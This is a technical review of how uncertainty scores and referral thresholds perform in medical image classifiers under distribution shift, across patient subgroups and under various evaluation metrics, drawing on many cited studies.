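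Some apparent errors are mistakes in the labels. Bungert and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for a lesion labelled malignant whose features lie deep among those of benign lesions. Sourav, Miti and Mony (2026), in *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation*, found 464 sets of identical photographs filed under more than one diagnosis in a public collection of eye images. In 167 of these sets, the same photograph was labelled both "glaucoma" and "healthy". No network can match both labels, so a test on such photographs can record a confident error however good the uncertainty score is.

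### Silent failures under three kinds of shift

Bungert and colleagues tested nine confidence scores under distribution shift, which is a difference between the training images and those met in use. They built four tasks from public data:

- **Skin lesions:** benign or malignant, from four collections of dermoscopy (magnified skin) photographs.
- **Chest X-rays:** the diagnoses that three large collections have in common.
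- **Cell microscopy:** fluorescence images from 51 laboratory batches.
- **Lung nodules:** benign or malignant on CT slices, according to the average rating of four readers.

They then created up to three kinds of shift for each task. They damaged images with noise, blur, distortion or changes in brightness; held out whole hospitals, collections or laboratory batches; and held out subtypes of disease, such as lung nodules with a spiky surface. For the skin lesions, the held-out subtypes were keratosis-like lesions, which are benign, and actinic keratosis, which the benchmark counts as malignant.

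The table gives the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) in per cent, where lower is better:

| Images | Score | No shift | Damaged images | New site or batch | Unseen subtype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | Softmax | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 49.3 |
| Skin | Softmax averaged over dropout | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 49.3 |
| Chest X-ray | Softmax | 15.3 | 18.6 | 23.1 | – |
| Chest X-ray | Softmax averaged over dropout | 14.9 | 17.9 | 22.1 | – |
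| Cells | Softmax | 13.3 | 55.6 | 32.4 | – |
| Cells | Softmax averaged over dropout | 12.6 | 56.5 | 31.8 | – |
| Lung nodules | Softmax | 6.7 | 8.2 | – | 12.1 |
| Lung nodules | Softmax averaged over dropout | 5.8 | 7.1 | – | 11.5 |

Every shift raised the AURC, and unseen skin subtypes raised it about ninetyfold. Even the best of the nine scores had an AURC of 45.5% on those subtypes. Averaging over dropout passes helped slightly in most of the other columns, and Bungert and colleagues rate it the best method overall.

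#### How much of this is the score's fault

AURC also rises when the classifier makes more errors, so 49.3% doesn't by itself show that the confidence score stopped working. The same figure could come from an error rate of about 49% if the score ranked the unseen lesions at random, about 81% if it ranked them perfectly, or only 18% if it ranked every error as more certain than every correct prediction. The result shows that the classifier and score together were unsafe on these lesions, but not how much each contributed.

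The dropout result for skin lesions is also odd, because all three dropout scores match softmax to three digits in every column, although they differ from it on the other three tasks. Dropout may have barely changed this network's outputs, or may not have been active. Either way, the skin results provide little evidence about whether variance from a method that does change the outputs would have helped.

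The benchmark covers total variance on the two yes/no tasks, where entropy ranks images in the same order. It doesn't include a Gaussian process layer or the variance between dropout passes.

#### Where the silent failures were

Bungert and colleagues also plotted the feature vectors of skin lesions from a held-out hospital. Some silent failures lay deep inside the wrong class, as the argument predicts, and others were outliers. Most, however, lay at the boundary between the classes, where a good confidence score should be low, so a better score might catch many of them. The score came from ConfidNet, an extra network, and the plot compresses the features into three dimensions, which can distort distances.

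The deep failures may have been few, since the AURC on lesions from new hospitals was only 0.80%. But when malignant lesions are rare, a classifier can miss many of them and still have a low AURC. If 2% of lesions were malignant, a classifier that called every lesion benign would have an error rate of only 2%.

No score was safest across all shifts. One learned score was the best of the nine on lesions from a New York hospital but did worse than others on lesions from Barcelona. On chest X-rays, dropout worsened results when the images were darkened and improved them when the images were brightened.

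### Referral on photographs from another country

Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019) first documented the problem for retinopathy in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*. They trained networks on the American EyePACS photographs and tested them on the APTOS collection from India, whose photographs came from different cameras and patients. Referral by dropout uncertainty worked less well on the Indian photographs, while an ensemble of dropout networks still worked well.

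Band, Rudner and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, extended this into the RETINA benchmark, with a larger network and more methods. On 2,929 Indian photographs, the results for referable disease were:

| Method | AUC, all cases | AUC, 50% referred | AUC, 70% referred | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy, 50% referred | Accuracy, 70% referred |
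|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 92.2 | 80.1 | 55.4 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 85.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 94.0 | 87.4 | 65.3 | 86.8 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.2 | 91.2 | 67.4 | 87.5 | 92.4 | 90.1 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 91.4 | 93.8 | 93.0 | 84.1 | 92.1 | 92.7 |

Mean-field variational inference learns a mean and a variance for every weight in the network.

The ordinary network's confidence was useless for choosing which Indian photographs to refer. Its accuracy implies about 404 errors in all, including about 128 among the 30% of photographs with the highest confidence. A random 30% would have contained about 121. A hospital that checked only the AUC without referral would have concluded that the move to India had gone well, because the networks had a higher AUC there than on American photographs (92.2 against 87.4 for the ordinary network).

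The deep ensemble gives more direct evidence of confident errors. Its accuracy implies an error rate of 9.9% among the 30% of photographs with the lowest uncertainty, but only about 4% among the next 20%. Differences in grading between countries may explain some of this gap, as with Jaskari and colleagues' results on Indian photographs.

Band and colleagues also simulated a shift in severity. They trained on grades 0 to 2 only and tested on 3,524 photographs of severe or proliferative disease. Referral worked in this test, with accuracy rising steadily as more cases were referred. Dropout reached 100% accuracy with about half the photographs referred, while the ordinary network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more. But the ordinary network, mean-field variational inference and one other method gave low uncertainty to many of the eyes they got wrong. These errors were all missed cases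 of advanced disease, because every eye in the test had it.

The method that worked best on Indian photographs was thus among the worst at flagging missed severe disease. In the 2019 comparison, that method had done badly on Indian photographs, while the ensemble of dropout networks did well. In RETINA, the AUC of such an ensemble fell from 94.1 to 62.3 with 70% of the cases referred. A hospital couldn't have relied on either study to choose a method for a different shift.

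### Distance-based layers on unfamiliar images

SNGP should be better suited to unfamiliar images than dropout, because its variance grows with distance from the training images. Meleti and Nirschl tested this on microscope images in February 2026. They measured the AUROC for detecting images from another dataset, which is the chance that such an image gets a lower maximum softmax probability than one from the dataset used for training.

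| Training images | Foreign images | Ordinary network | SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| White blood cells | White blood cells, another laboratory | 0.957 | 0.981 |
| White blood cells | Brain, bowel and heart tissue (five datasets) | 0.386–0.831 | 0.971–1.000 |
| Brain plaques | Blood, bowel and heart (five datasets) | 0.497–0.857 | 0.845–0.961 |
| Brain plaques | Brain plaques, another dataset | 0.464 | 0.448 |

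The ordinary network trained on blood cells was often more confident about other kinds of tissue than about blood cells. SNGP almost eliminated this problem.

In the last row, both networks do slightly worse than chance. The two plaque datasets share the same labels and look alike. The distance between them was 56.5 on a standard measure of how much image collections differ, compared with 214 or more for the other foreign datasets. The two blood-cell datasets were much further apart, at 307, which may be why SNGP could distinguish them even though the diagnostic task was the same.

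Meleti and Nirschl tested whether the score detected foreign images, not wrong predictions, and they report no accuracy on the second plaque dataset, so the 0.448 doesn't prove silent failure. If the network classified those plaques correctly, low uncertainty was appropriate. Conversely, a detector that flags 98% of cells from a new laboratory would be a nuisance if the network graded most of them correctly. Because the score was a softmax probability, the study also doesn't show how variance alone would have performed.

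#### A test on a retinal foundation model

In *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, Mardhani (2026) tested variance against errors under shift. RETFound is a foundation model, a network trained on a very large collection of images so that others could adapt it. Mardhani kept its 1,024 features fixed and fitted several output layers to them, including one that resembled SNGP.

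On 366 Indian photographs from the same collection as the training images, the SNGP-style layer missed only 3 of 154 referable eyes. Referring the 20% of photographs with the highest entropy removed all three misses. Mardhani then applied the same layer, without retraining, to 1,878 photographs from the separate DDR collection. It missed 616 of 844 referable eyes. The errors left after referring 20% of the photographs were:

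| Photographs referred | Missed disease | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 616 | 137 | 753 |
| Random 20% (expected) | 493 | 110 | 603 |
| Highest variance | 478 | 133 | 611 |
| Highest entropy | 519 | 59 | 578 |

Referral by variance left slightly more errors than random referral would. Referral by entropy did a little better in total, but it removed 57% of the false alarms and only 16% of the missed cases of disease, which a clinic would care about more.

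Of the tests of output-layer variance, this one matches the argument most closely, though the failure is so severe that something besides ordinary shift may be involved. The AUC fell to 0.58, whereas a plain softmax layer trained on DDR reached 0.87 with the same features, so the features carried information about the disease. Mardhani didn't test a plain softmax layer trained on the Indian photographs on DDR, so it is unclear whether the new collection or the SNGP-style layer caused the drop. The SNGP-style layer was also added to a fixed network without the full method's spectral normalisation.

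Uncertainty again helped catch missed disease once Mardhani trained an output layer on DDR itself. With uncertain weights in that layer, referring the least confident 20% cut missed disease from 129 eyes to 72. Referring the 20% with the highest variance between sampled predictions cut it to 75.

Pretraining on retinal images doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) found that a retinal foundation model was not reliably better than a general one on 242,000 photographs. The study did not test distribution shift separately.

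### Confidence after a change of equipment

Classifiers built on many foundation models show the same overconfidence on blood-cell images. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) trained a simple classifier of white blood cells on the features of each of 15 pretrained networks, some specialised in blood or pathology. They then tested the classifiers on three datasets from other microscopes and laboratories.

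The average gap between the classifiers' confidence and their accuracy was 0.4 percentage points on the original dataset and 35 points on the new datasets. Recalibrating with images from the original dataset reduced the gap only to 32 points, because the classifiers were already well calibrated on that dataset. Recalibrating with labelled images from each new dataset reduced it to 7 points. Artificial changes in stain colour did not reproduce the failure, so a laboratory that tests its system only on simulated shifts could miss the problem.

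Wrong predictions often came with high confidence. But a badly calibrated classifier can still be generally less confident in its wrong predictions than in its correct ones, and Sharma and Tapadiva did not measure this.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, come closer to measuring the ranking. They compare a classifier with an ideal one that has the same overall accuracy but accepts all its correct predictions before any wrong one. For a classifier with overall accuracy a, the ideal accuracy at coverage c is

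ideal accuracy = 1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a

A classifier that is right 80% of the time could ideally refer the 20% of cases it gets wrong and make no errors on the rest. If its accuracy on the 80% it keeps is 88%, the gap from the ideal is 12 points. Rabanser and Papernot found that this gap widened under shift, when test data differ from training data. One example was Camelyon17, a set of tissue patches for cancer detection whose test images come from a different hospital. They describe the classifiers as becoming confidently wrong, and they recommend pairing referral with a separate check for shift.

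The gap is a fairer measure than AURC, but it still depends on the classifier's accuracy. With a random ranking, the gap at c = a is 5 points for a classifier with 95% accuracy and 30 points for one with 70%. The Camelyon17 result would be more convincing if an error-detection AUROC were reported with it.

#### Thresholds that no longer fit

Even if the ranking remains good, a threshold fixed at one hospital may be wrong for another. Sourav and colleagues chose a threshold that correctly cleared 90% of the eyes without glaucoma in their own validation photographs. On REFUGE, a collection from other cameras, the same threshold cleared only 26.4%, giving about 530 false alarms among 720 normal eyes instead of the expected 72. The model's probabilities still ranked the eyes fairly well, with an AUC of 0.885, but the new cameras had shifted all the probabilities towards glaucoma. A version of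 RETFound that they trained for the task cleared 8.1% of normal eyes under a simpler preset rule.

These are thresholds for the diagnosis, and most of the resulting errors are false alarms. But an uncertainty score comes from the same features, so a new camera could also raise or lower it. A statistical guarantee on the threshold doesn't remove the problem. For example, the error bound in Gogulapati (2026), *ShiftGuard*, assumes that future images come from the same source as the calibration images.

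Uncertainty can still carry some information about error when accuracy collapses. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) studies networks that outline structures pixel by pixel. Under strong noise and blur, the overlap between the predicted and true outlines fell from 0.764 to 0.186 (1 is perfect), while the AUROC for detecting wrong pixels fell only from 0.765 to 0.655 (0.5 is chance). But the uncertainty was of little practical use, because most pixels were wrong and it couldn't pick out the few correct ones.

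### Effects on patient groups

An uncertainty score can work well on average and badly for one group of patients. Jones and colleagues studied this on five datasets, including 156,848 chest X-rays, by withholding predictions with low softmax confidence. As they withheld more, average accuracy on the remaining cases rose on every dataset. But accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy fell in a dataset of celebrity portraits, and on the chest X-rays it sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell. Using dropout for the confidence score gave similar results.

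To explain the pattern, they define a margin for each prediction, which equals the confidence if the prediction is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. Referring every case with a confidence below 1 removes all margins between −1 and 1. Suppose the margins in three patient groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1:

| Average margin in the group | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy, cases kept | Errors per 100 patients, no referral | Errors per 100 patients, among cases kept |
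|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 16 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 40 | 11 |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 60 | 23 |

Referral helps the first group most and lowers the accuracy of unflagged predictions in the third. Jones and colleagues prove that, for symmetric curves of a suitable shape, including bell curves, more referral steadily raises this accuracy in a group that starts above 50% and lowers it in a group that starts below.

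As the last two columns show, referral reduces the number of unreviewed errors in all three groups, because doctors read many of the cases that the model got wrong. But the third group has about four times as many errors as the first before referral, and about ten times as many unreviewed errors after it. A doctor who is reassured by the absence of a flag will be misled far more often about patients in the third group.

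Jones and colleagues also compared real referral with a hypothetical system that had the same average accuracy but spread its referrals evenly across groups. The real system did substantially worse for the worst-off group. When they trained the network for similar accuracy in every group, referral improved accuracy in all of them. This requires knowing each training patient's group, and for a shortcut such as a chest tube, someone has to notice the shortcut first.

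More recent medical studies have found large gaps in accuracy but did not test how referral affects them. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) reports that the share of retinopathy cases missed differed by 43 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 60 to 80. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) reports that a chest X-ray foundation model's miss rate differed by more than 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults for 45 of the 48 findings tested. If the analysis by Jones and colleagues applies here, referral by confidence would tend to widen such gaps, but this needs a direct test.

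High uncertainty can also put groups at a disadvantage. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that withholding uncertain predictions can increase disparities if uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. Patients in those groups would get the model's help less often. In a clinic with few doctors, they might also wait longer.

### A separate detector for foreign images

Defenders of variance can reply that a separate detector could reject foreign images before they reach the classifier, so that variance would only have to find errors among familiar ones. There is good evidence for such a detector. Leibig and colleagues' reconstruction network was much better than dropout uncertainty at recognising everyday photographs as foreign. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation under Distribution Shift via Difference Reconstruction* (2026) reconstructs the image from two intermediate layers of the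 classifier and uses the difference between the reconstructions as a warning. It detected several foreign datasets better than competing methods did when glaucoma photographs were the familiar images.

Using intermediate layers is sensible because they may still hold details that the last layer discards. An image whose features are typical at the output layer might have unusual features in an earlier layer. A detector completely separate from the classifier could also identify such an image as unusual.

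The reply is weaker when the shift is subtle. The plaque images from a second dataset were so similar to the training images that SNGP couldn't detect them, although a reconstruction method might do better. A malignant subtype photographed with a familiar camera could be harder still to detect, since only the lesion is new. Even a perfect detector of foreign images should let through the X-ray of the patient with pleural effusion but no chest tube, because the training set contains similar patients whom the network has learned to misclassify.

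An obvious but harmless shift also causes problems. If a hospital buys a new camera, the detector may reject almost every photograph, including the many that the classifier would grade correctly. Someone then has to decide whether to switch the detector off.

Labelled images from the new site would help with that decision. Sharma and Tapadiva used such images to correct most of the overconfidence, and Mardhani used them to restore useful referral. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* recommends using a small labelled sample to monitor how well the uncertainty detects errors. This can reveal a general failure, such as a camera that shifts every score, but it can easily miss rare failures. If a dangerous subtype occurs in 1 of 500 patients, a random sample of 300 has about a 55% chance of containing no cases.

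## Whether higher variance on errors makes a usable flag

Most studies that favour variance as a warning show that it is higher on average for wrong predictions than for right ones. But a clinic has to decide about one patient at a time, and two groups with clearly different averages can still overlap so much that a flag misses half the errors and most of the images it marks for doctors to review were classified correctly.

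### A significant difference and a weak flag

Suppose a network classifies 1,000 images and gets 100 wrong. Variances tend to be skewed, with a few very high values, so this example uses their logarithms. Suppose these follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for correct predictions and 1 for wrong ones.

With these curves, the average variance is 2.7 times as high on errors as on correct predictions. A t-test of this difference gives a t of about 9.5, a value that chance alone would produce less than once in a trillion tests. The error-detection AUROC is 0.76.

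Now flag every image with a log-variance above 1:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 143 | 50 | 193 |
| Accepted | 757 | 50 | 807 |

Doctors read the 193 flagged images and find 50 errors. A random 193 would contain only about 19, so the variance is informative. But three in four flags are false alarms, and the error rate among the accepted images falls only from 10% to 6.2%. A lower threshold would catch more errors, but doctors would have to read about 760 images to catch 95 of the 100.

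The t-test is easy to pass because its result depends on the number of images as well as the difference in variance. With 100 errors among 1,000 images, an AUROC of 0.56 would usually give p < 0.05, the conventional cut-off for significance. With 1,000 errors among 10,000 images, 0.52 would usually be enough.

#### When errors are rarer

The share of flags that mark real errors is called the precision. It depends on the error rate e, the share s of errors that the threshold flags and the share f of right predictions that it flags:

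precision = es / (es + (1 − e)f)

Suppose the network improves until only 2% of its predictions are wrong, while the two bell curves stay the same. The AUROC is still 0.76, and the threshold still catches half the errors:

| Error rate | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 of 100 | 143 | 26% | 6.2% |
| 2% | 10 of 20 | about 155 | 6% | 1.2% |

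In *Objective evaluation of deep uncertainty predictions for COVID-19 detection*, Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2022) tested three methods on chest X-rays: dropout, an ensemble and a combination of the two. Uncertainty was higher on wrong predictions for all three, but only 12% to 19% of the flags marked errors. Their figures are consistent with a test set of 131 images on which the dropout network made six errors. It flagged 42 images, including five of the six it got wrong. They point out that low precision is expected when the model is accurate.

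*Exploiting Uncertainties from Ensemble Learners to Improve Decision-Making in Healthcare AI* (2020) proposes a measure of how well an uncertainty score identifies missed disease. A fixed share of the negative results is flagged, starting with the most uncertain, and the measure is the fraction of flagged results that are false negatives. Fixing the share sets the workload in advance. Using only negative results prevents a score from rating well because it catches many false alarms but few missed cases.

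### A significance test used as evidence of calibration

Lolos, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2025), in *SGPMIL*, rely on a comparison of averages. Their system classifies whole microscope slides from many small patches. It uses a Gaussian process to give each patch a distribution over how much attention it should get, rather than using one in the output layer. The system draws from these distributions many times and classifies the slide with each draw. Its measure of uncertainty is the standard deviation of the resulting class probabilities.

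Lolos and colleagues compared the uncertainty of right and wrong predictions on BRACS (547 slides of breast tissue in three classes) and PANDA (10,609 prostate biopsies in six grades). Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different spreads, gave p < 0.05 on both. This supports their conclusion that misclassified slides have higher uncertainty, but not their conclusion that the uncertainty estimates are "well-calibrated".

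Welch's test can't establish that the standard deviations are calibrated, because calibration depends on their actual values and the test ignores their overall scale. If every standard deviation were ten times larger, the test would give exactly the same result, since the difference between the averages and its margin of error would both grow tenfold. A standard deviation of 0.2 also isn't a stated probability of error, so someone would have to decide what error rate it should correspond to before checking whether it does. Lolos and colleagues separately measured the calibration of their class probabilities, which compared well with that of most competing methods, but that result doesn't concern the standard deviations.

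The test is also weak evidence for a usable flag. Each PANDA test set had about 1,600 slides. If the system misgraded a fifth of them, and the uncertainties for correctly graded and misgraded slides followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of about 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, would be enough for significance.

Lolos and colleagues left two other datasets out of this comparison because the system made too few errors on them. On one, with 129 test slides, its balanced accuracy was 98%, which suggests only two or three errors. A clinic would most want to use a system this accurate, but testing whether its uncertainty marks errors would take many more slides.

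### Calibration and ranking

Bernhardt and colleagues use a small simulation to show that a model can rank cases correctly by their chance of being right even when its confidence is poorly calibrated. Two models assign the same labels to 10,000 cases. Each case has its own chance of being labelled correctly, drawn uniformly between 0% and 100%. Model 1's confidence equals that chance, while Model 2's is rescaled to the range from 90% to 100%, so a case with a 50% chance of being right gets a confidence of 95%.

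| | Expected calibration error | Error-detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| Model 2 | 0.45 | 0.82 |

Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. Model 2 is highly overconfident, but a clinic could refer the same cases with either model by setting the threshold at 50% for Model 1 and 95% for Model 2.

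A model can also have perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.5, if it gives every image a confidence of 90% and is right 90% of the time. Calibration still matters when someone acts on the probability itself. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Diagnosis in the Internet of Medical Things*, a review of connected diagnostic systems, warns that an overconfident model, even one that separates patients well, may be more dangerous if its probability triggers a patient's discharge.

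Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026), in *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, also treat a difference in averages as a sign of calibration. They subtract the mean entropy of right predictions from that of wrong ones. Their own results on 8,483 chest X-rays show why this is risky. After training, they tried several forms of temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant before softmax:

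| Adjustment | Expected calibration error | Gap in mean entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56% | 0.45 |
| One temperature, chosen to fit the labels | 0.39% | 0.43 |
| One temperature, chosen to fit a target curve | 0.47% | 0.41 |
| Two temperatures, chosen to fit the same curve | 1.00% | 0.51 |

The target curve is the paper's own proposal for how entropy should relate to confidence. The two adjustments that reduced calibration error also narrowed the gap, while the one that widened the gap nearly doubled calibration error.

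Comparing average uncertainty on correct and wrong predictions can give conflicting results. In the retinopathy experiment by Xu and colleagues, the mean entropy was 0.34 on correct predictions and 0.85 on wrong ones. With a new training loss, the means were 0.19 and 0.65. The difference fell from 0.51 to 0.46, but the ratio rose from 2.5 to 3.4, so whether the new loss separated errors better depends on whether one uses the difference or the ratio, a choice the AUROC doesn't require.

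#### Does calibration help referral?

*Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found that most calibration methods were useless or harmful for detecting errors, often because they brought the confidence of right and wrong predictions closer together. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports similar harm on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and finds that popular methods for detecting images unlike the training data often make error detection worse too. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) disputes the general conclusion and argues that proper techniques can help in certain tasks.

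The evidence from retinopathy is more favourable. *Role of calibration in uncertainty-based referral for deep learning* (2023) found that referral by uncertainty worked better with well-calibrated networks, and that recalibrating a trained network helped it identify photographs that were hard to classify.

This seems to contradict the simulation, but recalibration can sometimes change the order of the cases. Rabanser and Papernot show that an adjustment which preserves the order leaves the ranking part of the error untouched. Temperature scaling preserves it for yes/no predictions from a single network. It need not do so when a system averages several passes. Take two photographs and halve the raw score in every pass:

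| Photograph | Passes before | Average before | Passes after | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All 75% | 75% | All 63% | 63% |
| B | Half 98%, half 50% | 74% | Half 88%, half 50% | 69% |

The adjustment would make the clinic refer A first instead of B. Temperature scaling can also reorder predictions when there are three or more classes, even without averaging.

The retinopathy study varied the architecture and the amount of training data, so better training may explain why the better-calibrated networks also ranked their errors better. Good calibration therefore doesn't prove that a network ranks its errors well, and a clinic needs to measure the ranking again after any recalibration that could change it.

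### Variance that follows severity

Variance can also have a good AUROC while adding no information about an image beyond its predicted grade. This can happen when a model assigns a probability to each retinopathy grade and uses the variance of that distribution.

Let G be the grade, from 0 to 4, and μ its mean under the model. Since G is never above 4, G² is never above 4G, and so the mean of G² is at most 4μ. The variance is the mean of G² minus μ². Therefore

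variance ≤ 4μ − μ² = μ(4 − μ)

The variance reaches this limit when all the probability is on grades 0 and 4.

| Mean predicted grade | Highest possible variance |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 3.00 |
| 3.9 | 0.39 |

So the variance can be large only towards the middle of the scale. It has to be low on eyes with a predicted grade near 0, which make up most of a typical screening collection and which the network mostly gets right. Suppose 1,000 photographs fall into two groups, and the variance is identical within each:

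| Mean predicted grade | Variance | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 760 | 40 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 140 | 60 |

The average variance is 0.68 on errors and 0.32 on correct predictions, and the AUROC is 0.72 if ties count as half. But the variance can't separate correct from wrong predictions within either group, and flagging every predicted grade of about 2 would refer exactly the same photographs. A study could still report both results as support for variance. To rule out that the variance only tracks the predicted grade, a study has to compute the AUROC among images with similar predicted grades.

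The limit also keeps the variance low on some of the worst mistakes. If the network gives an eye with proliferative disease a mean grade of 0.1, the variance can't exceed 0.39, far below the 2.25 of an even split between grades 0 and 3.

On a scale of Gleason scores from 6 to 10, a prediction with mean μ can have a variance of at most (μ − 6)(10 − μ). When a model correctly grades a slide with a true score of 6, the mean is near 6, so the variance must be low. If the model grades that slide two points too high, the mean is near 8, where the limit is highest. Toledo-Cortés and colleagues found that variance rose with the size of the error on prostate slides, and some of that rise could come from the scale. The effect depends on the mix of slides, because for a slide with a true score of 8, the limit is highest when the model is correct and falls as the error grows.

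This limit doesn't apply to a Gaussian process layer, because its variance doesn't come from probabilities on a bounded scale. The layer still needs the same check if severe cases are rare in its training set.

### Accuracy that looks like good ranking

Risk–coverage curves avoid comparing averages, but Bernhardt and colleagues point out that an ensemble can have a lower curve than a single network simply because it makes fewer mistakes.

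Traub and colleagues found that the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) weights very confident errors disproportionately. When a clinic accepts only the few most confident predictions, a single error among them makes the error rate very high. With 1,000 images, an error on the most confident prediction adds about 11 times as much to AURC as an error halfway down the ranking.

In one comparison on everyday photographs, AURC favoured a dropout score over a competing method that had both higher accuracy and better ranking, because of a handful of very confident errors. Those images were ambiguous or mislabelled. A clinic that worries about silent failures may want to give confident errors extra weight, but this doesn't help if many of them are labelling mistakes.

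Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of accepted errors by all cases instead of by accepted cases. The most confident error then counts only about twice as much as one halfway down. They call the area under the new curve AUGRC, and for a classifier with accuracy a it is

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

Lower is better. When they used it to compare 13 confidence scores, the three best changed on five of six datasets.

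AUGRC still rewards accuracy, by design. The network in the 1,000-image example has an accuracy of 90% and an AUROC of 0.76, which gives an AUGRC of 0.027. A network with an accuracy of 95% and a random uncertainty score gets a slightly better AUGRC of 0.025. The second network may well be the better one to buy, because it leaves fewer errors unreviewed on average, but its uncertainty score is useless as a warning. A test of the warning therefore needs separate figures for AUROC and accuracy.

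### Thresholds, small samples and easy test sets

A threshold usually looks better on the images used to choose it than on new ones. Suppose a researcher sets it just low enough to flag every error in the test set. If the test set had six errors, about one future error in seven will go unflagged, even if nothing about the patients or cameras changes. With 100 errors, about one in 101 will.

Asgharnezhad and colleagues calculated results at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and then chose 0.3 as a good trade-off, so their figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Xu and colleagues chose their temperatures on validation images and applied them once to the test set. *AI-Assisted Nutrition Estimation and Exercise Support for Integrated Lifestyle Management*, which applies referral to food photographs taken for patients with diabetes, similarly set aside 400 images for calibration and tested on 420 others.

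Separating the images doesn't help much if the test set contains few errors. For an AUROC of 0.76, with bell curves as before, the approximate 95% intervals are:

| Wrong predictions | Right predictions | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 125 | 0.57 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 980 | 0.66 to 0.86 |
| 100 | 900 | 0.71 to 0.81 |

The number of errors largely determines the width. With 20 errors, adding a million right predictions would hardly narrow the interval.

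In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) studied such intervals for 19 models on each of 12 classification tasks. Even with 1,000 test images, the typical interval for the AUC of a diagnosis was wider than 0.05. When intervals missed the true value too often, the dataset usually had classes of very unequal size. Detecting errors in an accurate network involves an extreme imbalance of this kind, because correct predictions vastly outnumber wrong ones.

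The choice of images also matters. Toledo-Cortés and colleagues' retinal test had no borderline referable cases because of the missing grades. Xu and colleagues used only images labelled "No Finding" as their healthy chest X-rays, partly to reduce clinical ambiguity. They took the other two classes from different collections, and acknowledge that differences between the sources may have affected the results.

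Leaving out borderline cases can make a score look better than it will be in a clinic. Suppose 300 borderline images are added to the 1,000-image example. The classifier gets 90 of them wrong, and its right and wrong predictions on them have equally high variance, with a mean log-variance of 1. The AUROC falls from 0.76 to 0.71, although the score works as well as before on the original images.

### What a convincing test has to report

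A significant difference in average variance is worth reporting, but a clinic can't choose a flag on that basis. At a minimum, it needs:

- The numbers of right and wrong predictions for each true grade, and how the researchers selected the images, including whether they left out borderline or poor-quality ones.
- The error-detection AUROC with a confidence interval, both for the variance and for the probability of the predicted class, on the same predictions.
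- The AUROC of the variance among images with similar predicted grades, and among those with similar predicted probabilities.
- A threshold fixed on separate images, with counts of flags, errors caught, false alarms and errors left among the accepted cases. The counts should separate missed disease from other errors. Leibig and colleagues also compared referral by uncertainty with random referral of the same number of photographs, which shows how much of the improvement comes from the score.
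- The same counts from another site, with the threshold unchanged, and for each important patient group. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a review of diagnostic models, likewise calls for checks of coverage, subgroups and threshold stability before a clinic lets a model withhold its diagnosis.

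## Whether cases hard for the network are hard for doctors

Suppose a flag passes these tests and marks 200 of a clinic's 1,000 photographs. How the clinic should handle them depends on why their variance is high. One ophthalmologist can probably settle the cases that are hard only for the network, but cases on which ophthalmologists disagree may need a panel, a sharper photograph or another kind of test.

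### Errors that five networks share

In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five image networks on a public collection of dermoscopy photographs and found 823 that all five misclassified. If each network had made the same number of errors on random photographs, all five would have had at most about three errors in common.

Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then diagnosed 190 of the shared errors and 80 photographs that every network had classified correctly. They did not know the recorded labels. The counts below leave out photographs without a clear majority diagnosis.

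| | All five networks wrong | All five networks right |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' majority diagnosis matched the label | 45 of 152 (30%) | 49 of 74 (66%) |
| Melanomas that the majority recognised | 31 of 58 | 9 of 10 |
| Agreement between dermatologists (Fleiss' kappa: 0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.28 | 0.46 |

The photographs the networks misclassified were mostly hard for these dermatologists too, and referring all 152 would have corrected only 45 of the errors. But 31 of those 45 errors were missed melanomas, which a clinic most wants to catch. Some of that success reflects the dermatologists' caution, since they also diagnosed melanoma in 33 of the 94 other lesions.

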